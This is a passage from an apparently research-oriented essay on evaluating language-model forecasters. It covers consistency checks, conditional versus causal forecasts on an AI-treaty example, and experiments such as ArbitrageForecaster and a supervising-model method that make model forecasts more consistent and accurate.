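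The main danger is that later knowledge gets into the training data. An old book may come with a modern introduction, or a library may have recorded the wrong publication date. A single paragraph about the Second World War could reveal the answers to hundreds of questions. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* warns that such leakage takes many forms and can make evaluation results hard to trust.

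Even if the text is perfectly clean, the people who write the questions know what happened. Someone who asks in 2026 whether a new kind of bomb will end a war before 1950 has given away much of the answer. It would be safer to take questions from the period, such as predictions that newspapers and politicians argued about, and to include the many developments that people expected but never happened.

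We also have only one history to test against. Questions about European borders, industrial output and the number of independent countries in 1960 all depend heavily on the Second World War. A model could get hundreds of answers right or wrong because of one judgment about the war, so hundreds of questions might amount to a handful of independent tests. A model trained on the smaller amount of text that survives from before 1930 would also probably be much weaker than current systems, which limits how much we can learn about them from its results.

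Every question about whether humanity would die out by a date now past has resolved "no", so the forecaster who gave the lowest probability would always score best on a test made of such questions.

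## Conditional and counterfactual questions that never resolve

Suppose governments are negotiating a treaty that limits the training of powerful AI systems. A forecaster gives a 30% chance that they adopt it by 2030, and an 8% chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 if they do. If they reject the treaty, the 8% forecast is void, though we can still check whether it is consistent with her other answers. But a government needs to know the risk if it *chose* to adopt the treaty, and her other answers constrain that probability far less.

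### Rules for conditional forecasts

Write $T$ for the adoption of the treaty and $C$ for the catastrophe. The product rule, which the conditional check tests, requires

$$P(T\text{ and }C)=P(T)\,P(C\mid T)$$

so the forecaster must give a 30% × 8% = 2.4% chance that governments adopt the treaty and a catastrophe happens anyway. The rule extends to longer chains. If $V$ means that a major country secretly violates the treaty, then

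$$P(T\text{ and }V\text{ and }C)=P(T)\,P(V\mid T)\,P(C\mid T\text{ and }V).$$

With a 30% chance of adoption, a 40% chance of a violation after adoption and a 15% risk of catastrophe after a violation, the chance of all three is 1.8%. This check tests only the product, so errors in the individual probabilities can cancel. A forecaster who halves the chance of a violation and doubles the risk of catastrophe after one also gets 1.8%.

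The expected evidence check tests the law of total probability:

$$P(C)=P(T)\,P(C\mid T)+P(\text{not }T)\,P(C\mid\text{not }T).$$

Suppose the forecaster gives the treaty a 30% chance of adoption and puts the risk at 8% if governments adopt it and 4.6% if they reject it. Her overall estimate must then be 30% × 8% + 70% × 4.6% = 5.6%. If she changes only the chance of adoption, her overall estimate must still be between 4.6% and 8%.

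This check is weak when the condition is unlikely. If adoption had only a 1% chance, she could raise her estimate of the risk after adoption from 0% to 100%, and her overall estimate would need to rise by only one percentage point. The check is also weak when the condition is irrelevant. In one example from Paleka and colleagues, a forecaster estimates the probability that the space industry's annual revenue will exceed $1 trillion by the end of 2027, first given that the Democrats win the House of Representatives in 2026 and then given that they don't. The forecaster can pass by giving the same probability each time, without thinking about the election.

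The product rule was the best guide to accuracy in their study, but their threshold for failure is lenient for rare events. If a forecaster gives adoption a 30% probability and "adoption and catastrophe" 2.4%, her answers imply an 8% risk of catastrophe given adoption. She could instead state a risk of about 21% before the log-market score reached the failure threshold of 0.01. For catastrophic risks, evaluators should therefore also report the ratio between the stated probability and the one implied by the forecaster's other answers.

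Chen and Li measured violations of the product rule in their artificial worlds. The stated probability of two events together differed from the product the rule requires by an average of 8 percentage points for Jev, 13 for Kev, 14 for posttrained Qwen and 27 for base Qwen. This ranking almost matches the systems' ranking by accuracy when they gave probabilities for all the categories at once. But base Qwen was the second most accurate of the four on the yes-or-no questions, despite having the largest violations.

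### Bets on a condition that fails

A Dutch book against conditional forecasts has to make money even if the condition fails. When it fails, Paleka and colleagues treat the conditional question as void, and it adds nothing to the trader's profit, as if he got his stake back. A check of the product rule then has to cover three possible outcomes: governments adopt the treaty and a catastrophe follows, they adopt it and no catastrophe follows, or they reject it. If they reject it, "adoption and catastrophe" resolves "no", while "catastrophe if adopted" resolves "None".

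Suppose the forecaster gives "adoption and catastrophe" a 5% chance instead of 2.4%. A trader sells her a $1 ticket on both events for 5 cents. He buys from her a $1 ticket on a catastrophe given adoption for 8 cents, which she refunds if governments reject the treaty. He also buys 0.08 of a $1 ticket on adoption for 2.4 cents. His profits, in cents, are:

| Outcome | Ticket on both events | Conditional ticket | Ticket on adoption | Total |
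|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption and catastrophe | −95 | +92 | +5.6 | +2.6 |
| Adoption, no catastrophe | +5 | −8 | +5.6 | +2.6 |
| No adoption | +5 | 0 | −2.4 | +2.6 |

The guaranteed profit is exactly the gap between 5% and 2.4%.

In Paleka and colleagues' logarithmic market, the trader moves the three prices to values $p$, $q$ and $pq$ that satisfy the product rule and earn him the same amount in all three outcomes. In this example, he moves adoption from 30% to 30.8%, the conditional risk from 8% to 11.3%, and the chance of both from 5% to 3.5%. He earns about 0.005, half the amount that counts as a failure.

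If an evaluator counted void questions as "no", consistent forecasters would fail the consistency check. The conditional ticket would pay out in the same cases as the ticket on both events, so a forecaster who gave 8% for the conditional and 2.4% for both events would seem to have given one event two probabilities.

### Adoption is evidence about the world

The forecaster expects a higher risk with the treaty (8%) than without it (4.6%). This looks like an argument against the treaty, but she may believe that it cuts the risk in half. Governments might adopt it mainly after frightening accidents with AI, just as they tend to mandate masks when many people are dying. Suppose she thinks there is a 25% chance that the world is "alarming" in this sense and a 75% chance that it is "calm":

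| | Alarming world | Calm world |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of adoption | 90% | 10% |
| Risk with the treaty | 10% | 2% |
| Risk without the treaty | 20% | 4% |

Governments adopt the treaty in 22.5% + 7.5% = 30% of cases, and the world is alarming in three quarters of those. The risk given adoption is therefore ¾ × 10% + ¼ × 2% = 8%. When governments reject the treaty, the world is calm 96% of the time, so the risk is only 4.6%.

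A causal forecast estimates the risk if governments adopted the treaty whether or not the world was alarming. That risk would be 25% × 10% + 75% × 2% = 4%. If they rejected it in both kinds of world, the risk would be 25% × 20% + 75% × 4% = 8%. Researchers write the causal risk as $P(C\mid do(T))$, where $do(T)$ means that someone intervenes to bring $T$ about. $P(C\mid T)$ is the risk when we only learn that $T$ happened.

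| | With the treaty | Without the treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional forecast | 8% | 4.6% |
| Causal forecast | 4% | 8% |

All four numbers are consistent with each other, so no consistency check would reveal the mistake of reading the top row as the effect of the treaty. Questions to AI systems have the same ambiguity. If someone asks for "the risk if governments adopt the treaty", either 8% or 4% could be a reasonable answer, and a model that switches between the two meanings will seem to contradict itself. Evaluators should ask for each number separately and specify which one they mean.

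### Whether conditional markets can guide policy

Robin Hanson, the economist who proposed the refuge tickets, has long argued that governments should let betting markets guide their policy choices. Traders would bet on what some measure of national welfare will be if the government adopts a policy, and on what it will be if the government does not. The government would choose whichever option had the better price, and bets on the other option would be void. Hanson calls this system *futarchy*.

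Critics object that these prices are conditional forecasts. If the traders agreed with the forecaster above, the markets would show an 8% risk with the treaty and 4.6% without it, and the government would reject a treaty that halves the risk.

Hanson replies that this distortion arises only if the decision-makers act on something that the traders don't know. If the traders knew that the world was alarming, the prices would be 10% with the treaty and 20% without it. If they knew that it was calm, the prices would be 2% and 4%. The prices would support the treaty either way. He therefore suggests letting government insiders trade, so that prices reflect what they know.

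The blogger Dynomight doubts that this is enough. Even if the government always follows the prices, those prices depend on what other traders know. A trader betting on what a policy will achieve if it wins must consider that it will probably win only if other traders have learned something good about the world. Hanson accepts that such effects exist but considers them minor.

Randomization would remove the distortion. The government could promise to settle one decision in twenty by tossing a coin, and refund the bets on the rest. Since the coin toss doesn't depend on anything else in the world, the conditional risk would equal the causal risk. The government would sometimes have to choose the option it thinks is worse, which may be acceptable for hundreds of minor regulations, but no government would toss a coin over a global AI treaty. Also, few traders would lock up their money until 2100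 for a 95% chance of a refund.

Void bets also make manipulation cheaper. A rich opponent of the treaty could push up the price of "catastrophe if adopted". If the government then rejects the treaty, she gets all her money back. Other traders could normally profit by correcting a false price, but they have little reason to if they also expect a refund.

I think Hanson is right that better-informed traders would reduce the problem. But for a one-time decision about a catastrophic risk, nobody could check how much of the problem remained, and a government would be unwise to treat the difference between two conditional prices as the effect of its policy.

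### What consistency implies about a causal forecast

A forecaster's ordinary answers do set some limits on her causal ones. Tian and Pearl, in *Probabilities of Causation* (2000), give the general result:

$$P(T\text{ and }C)\ \le\ P(C\mid do(T))\ \le\ 1-P(T\text{ and not }C).$$

To see why, divide the possible worlds into those where governments would adopt the treaty anyway and those where they would not. Making them adopt it changes nothing where they would have done so anyway, so the 2.4% chance of "adoption and catastrophe" remains. In the other 70% of cases, we need the chance $r$ that a catastrophe would have happened if governments had adopted the treaty after all. The causal risk is

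$$P(C\mid do(T))=P(T)\,P(C\mid T)+P(\text{not }T)\,r=0.024+0.7\,r.$$

The forecaster's ordinary answers tell us nothing about $r$, which could be anything from 0 to 1. The causal risk can therefore lie anywhere between 2.4% and 72.4%. (In her picture of alarming and calm worlds, $r$ is about 2.3%, which gives the 4% we found above.)

If she answered 1%, she would contradict herself, because she already gives a 2.4% chance to the treaty and a catastrophe both happening. For catastrophic risks, this lower limit is more useful than the upper one because it reveals when forecasters are too optimistic about what a policy would achieve.

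Tian and Pearl also show that these limits are the tightest possible without further assumptions. Every possible world belongs to one of eight types, depending on whether governments adopt the treaty, whether a catastrophe would happen with it, and whether one would happen without it. The probabilities of these types must add up to 100%, and each ordinary forecast fixes the sum of some of them. Tian and Pearl used linear programming to find the highest and lowest values of the causal quantities that these constraints allow. For every causal risk from 2.4% to 72.4%, some assignment of probabilities to the eight types fits all of the forecaster's other answers.

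The width of the range always equals the probability that governments do *not* adopt the policy. If we keep the conditional risk at 8% and vary only the chance of adoption, we get:

| Chance of adoption | Lowest consistent causal risk | Highest consistent causal risk |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7.2% | 17.2% |
| 30% | 2.4% | 72.4% |
| 5% | 0.4% | 95.4% |
| 1% | 0.08% | 99.08% |

Consistency is therefore least informative about policies that are unlikely to be adopted, but people often want forecasts to help them decide whether an unpopular proposal deserves more support.

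Consistency with her ordinary forecasts does not even determine whether the treaty helps. The same reasoning puts the causal risk without the treaty between 3.2% and 33.2%, so adopting the treaty could lower the risk by up to 30.8 percentage points or raise it by up to 69.2. Whatever a forecaster's ordinary answers are, the widths of the ranges with and without the treaty add up to 100 points, and "no effect" remains possible.

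An evaluator could ask the forecaster for $r$ directly: "In the worlds where governments reject the treaty, how likely would a catastrophe have been if they had adopted it?" This check is much stricter, because the forecaster's causal risk would then have to equal 0.024 + 0.7$r$ exactly. But $r$ never resolves either, so a forecaster could pass with a badly wrong value of $r$.

### Assumptions that narrow the range

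The simplest assumption is that adoption is as good as random, meaning there is no *confounding*. The causal risk then equals the conditional risk, 8%. The assumption would hold if a coin toss decided adoption, but it is hard to believe of governments that respond to alarming events.

Another possible assumption is that the treaty can never cause a catastrophe that would not have happened without it. If so, where governments reject the treaty, adopting it could at most leave the existing 3.2% chance of a catastrophe unchanged. The highest possible causal risk falls from 72.4% to 2.4% + 3.2% = 5.6%, which is the overall probability of a catastrophe. (Tian and Pearl state the result for things that can only do harm, such as exposure to a toxin, and we have swapped the labels.)

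A forecaster who insists that the treaty can only help therefore contradicts herself if she puts the causal risk at 7%. She also can't keep her 8% conditional risk and treat adoption as random, since the causal risk would then be 8% too. It isn't obvious that the treaty can only help, though. It might drive research into secret laboratories and so cause a catastrophe that open development would have avoided.

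The forecaster could also name the common causes of adoption and catastrophe. Knowing which worlds are alarming does not narrow the range by itself, because applying the limits to alarming and calm worlds separately and averaging the results gives 2.4% and 72.4% again. We also have to assume that nothing else connects adoption with risk, so that among equally alarming worlds adoption is as good as random. The causal risk is then 4%, the average of the risks with the treaty in alarming and calm worlds, weighted by how common each kind of world is.

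None of these assumptions follows from consistency. To defend them, a forecaster needs evidence about how governments make decisions and how treaties work.

### Would the treaty have prevented it?

Some counterfactual questions look back at an event that has already happened. Suppose governments reject the treaty, a catastrophe follows, and the survivors ask whether the treaty would have prevented it. Even if they somehow knew that the causal risks were exactly 4% with the treaty and 8% without it, they could not give a precise answer. Tian and Pearl's lower limit is

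$$\frac{P(C)-P(C\mid do(T))}{P(\text{not }T\text{ and }C)}=\frac{0.056-0.04}{0.032}=50\%$$

and the upper limit is 100%. The uncertainty remains because the causal risks are averages. A treaty that prevents some catastrophes and causes others can have the same averages as one that prevents fewer and causes none. If it can't cause any, the answer is exactly 50%.

Later work makes these limits narrower or more general. Kuroki (2012), in *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"*, narrows them by measuring other characteristics of the cases. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) narrows them when what causes what is only partly known. Shu and Li (2026), in *Unified Sharp Bounds on Probabilities of Causation*, prove the narrowest possible limits for causes and effects with more than two values, such as a treaty that governments could adopt in a strong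 form, adopt in a weak form or reject.

### Policies with known effects

Researchers cannot observe $r$ for a future treaty, but economists have estimated the effects of many past policies. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (Yanjie He, 2026) tested GPT-5.2, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 on 40 such policies. At least one peer-reviewed study of each policy had used a credible method for separating cause from correlation, such as a randomized trial. The models had to say whether the policy increased the outcome, decreased it or had no significant effect, or in some cases answer a yes-or-no question. Each model was tested on each policy ten times with each of five prompts, for a total of 8,000 trials.

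The models were right in 79.6% of the trials, but this overstates their skill. On the 14 yes-or-no questions, they were right 98.7% of the time, but the right answer to at least 13 of these was "no", so a general tendency to say "no" would have scored almost as well. On the 26 questions with three options, they were right 69.3% of the time, with individual models ranging from 51.7% (GPT-4.1) to 94.3% (GPT-5.2).

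Taking the most common of the ten repeated answers to each question raised overall accuracy only from 79.6% to 80.5%, and from 69% to 71.9% on questions with three options and counterintuitive answers. If the errors were random, this should have removed many of them. When the models were wrong, they mostly gave the same wrong answer every time, so an evaluator who measured only how well repeated answers agreed would have trusted many wrong ones. For example, the models were right only 39% of the time about a well-known experiment in which fining parents for collecting their children late from daycare made them come late more often.

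Changing the prompt revealed more than repeating it. On the three-option questions, accuracy was 72% with a plain question, 94% when the prompt told the model to list causal channels and confounders first, and 34.2% when the prompt mentioned an invented consensus among analysts that the policy had no effect. Comparing answers across prompts would have exposed many of them as unreliable, but it would not have shown which prompt produced the right ones.

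These results probably overstate how well the models would do on new policies, because Yanjie He chose studies prominent enough to be in the training data. Accuracy was unrelated to how often other researchers had cited a study, which suggests that the models did more than recall famous results, but 40 cases are too few to rule out recall. The models also had to predict only the direction of an effect. A model could correctly predict that a treaty lowers the risk and still be wrong by a factor of ten about how much.

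### Causal answers that fit together and are wrong

*Compositional Causal Reasoning Evaluation in Language Models* (Maasch, Hüyük et al., 2025) tests whether a model's answers about parts of a causal process add up to its answer about the whole. In a linear causal model, the total effect of a policy is the sum of its direct effect and its effect through an intermediate step. Suppose a treaty lowers AI risk by 4 percentage points, 3 by slowing AI development and 1 directly. If a model answers 6 points in total, 4 from slower development and 2 directly, its answers are consistent but all three are wrong.

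They therefore score *internal consistency*, whether the answers agree with each other, separately from *external validity*, whether the answers agree with the truth. This gives four kinds of reasoner, including "invalid-consistent" ones like the model in the example. A reasoner can also be valid and inconsistent, presumably because two estimates can both be close to the truth but differ.

The experiment gave a math word problem to seven models from the Llama, Phi and GPT families, with and without step-by-step reasoning. The results ranged from wrong and inconsistent to right and consistent. For every model except OpenAI's o1, errors increased as the causal paths became more complex. That is a bad sign for forecasts about AI treaties, because the path from signing to lower risk has many steps and no agreed causal diagram.

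Failing such a check is also less conclusive than failing the product rule. Direct and indirect effects are only guaranteed to add up to the total effect in a linear model. If slowing down AI development also makes inspections more effective, the two effects need not add up to the total, and a forecaster can say they don't without contradicting herself. Evaluators can only test causal consistency against a causal model that the forecaster accepts.

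### Worlds that researchers can run twice

Researchers can replay a simulated history with one thing changed and see what would have happened. IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, applied this idea to human forecasters in its FOCUS programme (short for "Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings"), using simulations such as the strategy game *Civilization V*.

*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) is a similar test for AI models that uses Freeciv, an open-source game modelled on the Civilization series. Computer players run several civilizations, which build cities, make discoveries and fight wars. The benchmark stops each game at turn 60 and gives the forecaster a report on its state and history. The forecaster predicts what the game will look like 30 to 210 turns later. One question is whether a civilization called Komi will have more than 25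 cities by turn 240.

The benchmark makes a counterfactual question answerable by copying the saved game, changing one thing, and continuing the changed copy. Lee and colleagues tried two changes, switching a civilization's government to a republic and giving it 500 extra pieces of gold. They scored each model's original forecast, and the forecast it made after being told of the change, against what happened in the changed game. All nine models did better on average when told of the change, with gains of 0.029 to 0.057 for the republic and 0.013 to 0.062 for the gold.

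When Lee and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 a meaningless condition as a placebo, its Brier score was 0.165, close to the 0.169 of its original forecasts. With the switch to a republic, its score was 0.360, much worse than the 0.25 it would have got by answering 50% to everything. This shows that the model reacted to the content of the condition and not merely to the word "if". The most likely explanation for the bad score is that the changed games were much harder to predict, so knowing about the change improved the forecasts, but not enough to make them good. Lee and colleagues describe these experiments as demonstrations rather than a full test of causal forecasting.

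Even without interventions, the nine models' average Brier score worsened from 0.205 for forecasts 30 turns ahead to 0.264 for forecasts 210 turns ahead. The latter score is also worse than always answering 50%. The models underestimated disasters too. Lee and colleagues cite *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026), a companion study of the same games, which found that at the longest horizons a civilization's treasury ended up below the model's 10th-percentile forecast about half the time.

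Performance in the games is somewhat related to real forecasting performance. Across 30 models, Brier scores in the game had a rank correlation of 0.43 with those on ForecastBench, a benchmark of real questions. The correlation was 0.63 for the shortest horizon but only 0.17 for 150 turns ahead, so it is weakest at some of the horizons we care about most. Computer players that follow fixed rules are also a poor substitute for governments that read forecasts and react to them.

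Nobody has yet used these games to find out whether consistent causal forecasts are more accurate. Lee and colleagues suggest asking about the same outcome under several conditions and checking the answers against the laws of probability. They also suggest running each game many times from the same starting point, with different random events, to estimate the true probability instead of observing a single outcome. Researchers could combine the two ideas by letting some civilizations become republics on their own and forcing others to, which would give them both $P(C\mid T)$ and $P(C\mid do(T))$ for outcomes such as the loss of a capital. They could then test whether models that pass the consistency checks estimate both probabilities correctly or give the conditional answer to the causal question.

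## Experiments that make forecasts more consistent

Among unmodified AI forecasters, the more consistent ones tended to be more accurate. This doesn't show that consistency made them accurate, since general ability could produce both. A more direct test is to make one forecaster's answers more consistent and see whether its Brier score improves. If it did, developers would have a way to improve forecasts about 2100 without waiting for outcomes.

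### Correcting forecasts by trading against them

Paleka and colleagues built a system called ArbitrageForecaster that repairs forecasts with their log-market arbitrage score. The prices to which the trader moves the market are consistent, so they can also serve as corrected forecasts. The system answers a question in three steps:

1. It writes one or more logically related questions, such as the negation of the original.
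2. It puts each question to an ordinary forecaster separately.
3. It calculates the trader's prices and returns the price for the original question.

For two wordings of the same question, the corrected forecast is the average of the two answers in log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. Answers of 50% and 60% both become about 55%.

The system can still fail the check that it corrects for. Suppose the ordinary forecaster gives 50% to a question, 60% to a rewording of it, and 70% to a rewording of the rewording. Asked the first question, the system combines 50% and 60% and answers 55%. Asked the second, it combines 60% and 70% and answers 65%. Applying the correction again to the system's own answers can shrink this gap. Paleka and colleagues prove that if the answers settle at values strictly between 0% and 100% with repeated corrections, the violation goes to zero.

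Repeating the correction is expensive, though, because correcting for all ten checks takes 49 model calls per question, and each further round multiplies that number by 49. The researchers estimated that, with GPT-4o-mini, one round would cost $0.02 per question and four rounds would cost about $2,500 per question. Repeating the conditional checks would also create questions of the form "P, given that Q given R", which have no meaning in probability theory. The researchers therefore tried only the negation, paraphrase and expected evidence checks, and one combination of the first two.

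The table shows results on the 2024 news questions after four rounds of correction. For expected evidence, the system made four corrections in a row, each with a new related question. All rows except the last give the average log-market score, and lower is better in every row.

| | No correction | Corrected for negation | Corrected for paraphrase | Corrected for both | Corrected for expected evidence |
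|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.036 | 0.004 | 0.024 | 0.003 | 0.025 |
| Paraphrase | 0.013 | 0.005 | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.005 |
| Expected evidence | 0.015 | 0.007 | 0.012 | 0.005 | 0.007 |
| And | 0.006 | 0.035 | 0.004 | 0.012 | 0.001 |
| But | 0.053 | 0.107 | 0.048 | 0.083 | 0.035 |
| Conditional | 0.062 | 0.131 | 0.071 | 0.077 | 0.040 |
| Double conditional | 0.084 | 0.136 | 0.079 | 0.115 | 0.044 |
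| All ten checks | 0.030 | 0.046 | 0.026 | 0.031 | 0.017 |
| Brier score | 0.185 | 0.201 | 0.175 | 0.202 | 0.173 |

Correcting for negation almost eliminated negation violations, but it doubled conditional violations and made the forecasts less accurate. An evaluator who tested only negation and paraphrase would have seen a large improvement and missed both problems.

The checks with more violations ("and", "but" and conditional) all fail when a forecaster gives too high a probability to two things both happening. Perhaps GPT-4o-mini's answers were too low when it was asked whether it would *not* be the case that both happen, and the correction then raised its probability that both would. This is a guess, since Paleka and colleagues don't offer an explanation.

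The loss of accuracy is compatible with the theorem that moving to the nearest consistent forecast never increases total squared error, because the theorem concerns the total over all the related questions, whereas the Brier score here covers only the original ones. If P happens, the forecaster who gives P 20% and not-P 90% reduces her squared error on not-P by 0.0875 when she moves to 15% and 85%, but increases her error on P by 0.0825. Someone who scores only P will conclude that the correction did harm. If a model handles negated questions badly, making its two answers consistent can make the better one less accurate.

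Brier scores improved by about 5% with the paraphrase correction and 6% with the expected evidence correction. Paleka and colleagues had thought the expected evidence correction would help everywhere, because it makes the forecaster consider another relevant event. They concluded that the evidence for this was unclear and that no correction reliably improved accuracy. Both corrections also combine several answers into one, and averaging several answers usually improves a forecast whether or not the questions are logically related. A comparison with plain averaging is needed to separate the effect of consistency from the effect of averaging.

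### A second model that reads the reasoning

*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026), from MIT and a laboratory of the investment firm Bridgewater, makes that comparison and several others. It starts from the problem that probabilities alone don't show which of two contradictory answers is more reliable. Suppose a forecaster gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least one point and a 50% chance of winning by at least five. The nearest consistent forecast is 45% for both. If the true chances are 50% and 40%, this correction improves both answers. If they are 40% and 30%, the first answer was right and the correction makes it wrong. The forecaster's reasons for the two answers might show which one rests on better evidence.

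Yuan and colleagues use a three-stage method. First, Claude Opus 4.7 writes questions related to the original: its negation, a set of alternatives of which exactly one must happen, and a chain of events each of which implies the next. Together with the original, these form a cluster of about seven questions. Another model call removes faulty clusters. The researchers checked 50 of the surviving clusters for each type of relation and found no errors, so an error rate above about 6% is unlikely for any type.

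Second, GPT-5.1 searches the web and answers each question separately, giving a probability and its reasons. Third, a much smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, reads all the questions, probabilities and reasons in the cluster and produces a new probability for each question. They trained this supervising model to minimize

$$0.33\,L_{\text{Brier}}+0.34\,L_{\text{proximity}}+0.33\,L_{\text{consistency}}.$$

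The first term is the Brier score on the original questions, the second penalizes moving far from GPT-5.1's forecasts, and the third penalizes violations.

The training questions came from ForecastBench and had resolved before March 2026. The test used 1,587 questions that ForecastBench released between May and July 2026, after the supervising model's release. The Brier score improved by 9.3%, from 0.152 to 0.138, and the three measures of violation fell by 82% to 90%. Before the correction, GPT-5.1's probabilities for a question and its negation typically added up to about 22 percentage points more or less than 100% (root mean square), compared with about 7 points afterwards.

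### Where the accuracy came from

This looks like the first clear case of a forecaster becoming much more consistent and more accurate at the same time. But Yuan and colleagues also tested nine alternatives, and their results suggest that the gain in consistency did not cause the gain in accuracy.

| Treatment of GPT-5.1's forecasts | Change in Brier score | Change in negation and "exactly one" violations | Change in violations of ordering |
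|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
| Full method without the consistency penalty | −9.7% | −52% | −37% |
| Ten runs of the same question instead of related questions | −8.9% | −58% | −50% |
| Plain average of ten runs | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
| Untrained GPT-5.1 in place of the supervising model | −5.8% | −18% | −2% |
| Nearest consistent forecast | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| Full method without the reasons | −2.7% | −82% | −79% |
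| Pulling forecasts towards the cluster's average | −0.9% | −3% | −24% |
| Pushing forecasts away from 50% | +1.7% | +28% | +5% |
| GPT-5.1 told to reconcile the probabilities, without seeing the reasons | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |

Removing the consistency penalty from the training did not reduce accuracy, and replacing the related questions with ten runs of the same question barely reduced it. Neither difference from the full method is statistically significant. Removing the reasons eliminated most of the gain in accuracy, although the forecasts remained almost as consistent.

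Two results for GPT-5.1 show that making forecasts more consistent is different from making them more accurate. When the model was told to make the probabilities satisfy every rule, it did so perfectly, but the forecasts got worse. When it was given the questions, probabilities and reasons without an instruction to satisfy the rules, it improved the Brier score by 5.8% but left most of the violations in place.

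Across all ten treatments, the rank correlation between the change in Brier score and the change in the first group of violations is only about 0.1. The treatments aren't a random sample, so this figure doesn't estimate a general relationship. It does show that the correlations found among unmodified models may not hold when people change the models' consistency directly.

The gains could plausibly come from better evidence. Each run of GPT-5.1 does its own web search, so a supervising model given seven or ten sets of reasons has the results of several searches to draw on. Training on outcomes could then make it give more weight to the more reliable kinds of reasons. Simply averaging ten runs gave a 6.6% improvement, and the full method's advantage over averaging could be due to chance ($p = 0.21$).

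If anything, greater accuracy seems to cause greater consistency, rather than the reverse. The version without a consistency penalty still removed 37% to 67% of each kind of violation, and the version that never saw a related question removed 50% to 72%. Random errors make forecasts both inaccurate and inconsistent, so a treatment that reduces them will improve both. Someone who improves consistency by other means shouldn't expect the same gain in accuracy.

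The full method also needs outcomes to compute its Brier term, and long-horizon questions, such as those about 2100, have none yet. Without that term, nothing in the training would favor a true forecast over a false one. For a question and its negation, the two remaining terms are smallest when each answer moves by about 40% of the gap between their sum and 100%. Answers of 20% and 90% would become about 16% and 86%. This adjustment is a weaker version of moving to the nearest consistent forecast, which improved accuracy by only 2.8%.

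Developers could instead train the supervising model on questions that resolve within months and then apply it to distant ones. Yuan and colleagues did not test this. A model might learn from short-run questions, for example, that a recent poll is better evidence than a general argument. That lesson could be useless or harmful for questions about AI risk, which have few relevant polls and many general arguments.

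### Asking related questions together

Changing how the questions are asked can make a model's forecasts more consistent without retraining. In their main experiment on stock returns, Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B about 14 related events in 14 separate sessions. When they put all 14 events into a single query, the average arbitrage profit fell from 0.0021 to about the level that rounding to four decimal places would produce. Asking about an event and its complement together also reduced violations, but asking together about other pairs of events, where neither contained the other, increased them.

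In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) made a similar comparison with questions from ForecastBench. They tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 2.5 32B on 30 sets of questions. Ten sets consisted of a question and its negation, ten of two wordings of one question, and ten of a question with six increasingly demanding thresholds. The models answered each question in a new chat, then answered the questions one after another in a single chat where their earlier answers stayed visible.

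In separate chats, the models contradicted themselves in more than half of the sets for almost every combination of model and check. Gemini gave a 35% chance that China would blockade or quarantine Taiwan before September 2026, and an 88% chance that it would not. It also gave Nvidia's stock an 80% chance of closing below $150 on some day in 2026, but a 90% chance of closing below $140. In a single chat, Gemini contradicted itself in 10% of the sets and Gemma in one of the 30.

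The exact rates deserve some caution because the study is small and Filbry and colleagues counted any difference as a violation, even one percentage point. Some of their pairs are also not logically equivalent or complementary. In one pair, the first question is whether Elon Musk will be removed as Tesla's chief executive before 2027, and its supposed negation is whether he will still hold the job on January 1, 2027. He could also resign, so a forecaster can consistently give the two probabilities that total less than 100%. Another pair equates courts "blocking" a rule with "striking it down", although a court can block a rule temporarily and later uphold it. These flaws can't explain the difference between separate and single chats, because the models were given the same questions both times.

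Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models can apply the basic rules of probability but have no persistent set of beliefs to draw on across conversations. This reading is reasonable, and it is good news for someone who needs a usable set of numbers, though less so for someone who wants to know whether to trust them.

On the Taiwan questions, if Gemini gives its 35% first and can see that answer when it reaches the negation, it only has to subtract from 100% to get 65%. If the negation comes first, it might answer 88% and then 12%. Both pairs are consistent, but the first puts the chance of a blockade almost three times as high as the second. Asking in separate chats showed that the model had no settled estimate, which a single chat would have hidden. Filbry and colleagues didn't measure whether the answers in the single chats were any more accurate.

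### Irrelevant remarks and repeated answers

Andrews and Sarkar also tested seven short personal notes in their prompts to GPT-OSS-120B, and at least six significantly increased violations. Even "I had coffee this morning, by the way" had an effect. The largest effects came from a note expressing the user's optimism and one in which the user claimed to know little about forecasting but had a gut feeling that the probability was around 70%. Some irrelevant details increased violations about tenfold.

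A user's guess of 70% could produce violations through *anchoring*, the tendency to move an estimate towards a number just seen. Suppose a model would normally give an event 30% and its complement 70%, but moves every answer a tenth of the way towards 70%. The event rises to 34% while the complement stays at 70%, so the total is 104%. This contradiction arises because the user attached the same guess to opposite questions. If the user asked only about the event, as in an ordinary conversation, the model would still answer 34% instead of 30%, but there would be no second answer to reveal the distortion.

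Relevant information did not always make forecasts more consistent either. Telling the model how many of the past 60 returns fell into each range helped, but instructing it to count them itself made its forecasts much less consistent, perhaps because it made different counting mistakes in different sessions. Naming the company raised violations slightly, and adding a news headline raised them a lot. The headline could contain useful information, so adding it may have made the forecasts more accurate while making them less consistent.

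Averaging repeated answers barely reduced GPT-OSS-120B's violations, since 95% of its answers never changed.

GPT-5.1 with web search behaved differently in the study by Yuan and colleagues. Averaging ten independent runs should cut the noise in the mean squared violation by 90% and leave the systematic part unchanged, so the observed drop gives a rough estimate of how much of the inconsistency was noise. Negation violations fell by 76%, which implies that noise made up about 85% of them. Violations among sets of alternatives fell by only 21%, so noise made up less than a quarter of those. When GPT-5.1 judged several alternatives one at a time, systematic errors, such as overestimating each option when considering it alone, were the main reason its probabilities didn't add up to 100%.

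An evaluator should ask each question several times and report consistency violations in single answers separately from those that remain after averaging. Violations that remain after averaging reflect the model's systematic tendencies, while those in single answers also reflect random variation. Single-answer violations still matter because a person who asks a model about AI risk once sees only one answer.

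### When agreement costs nothing

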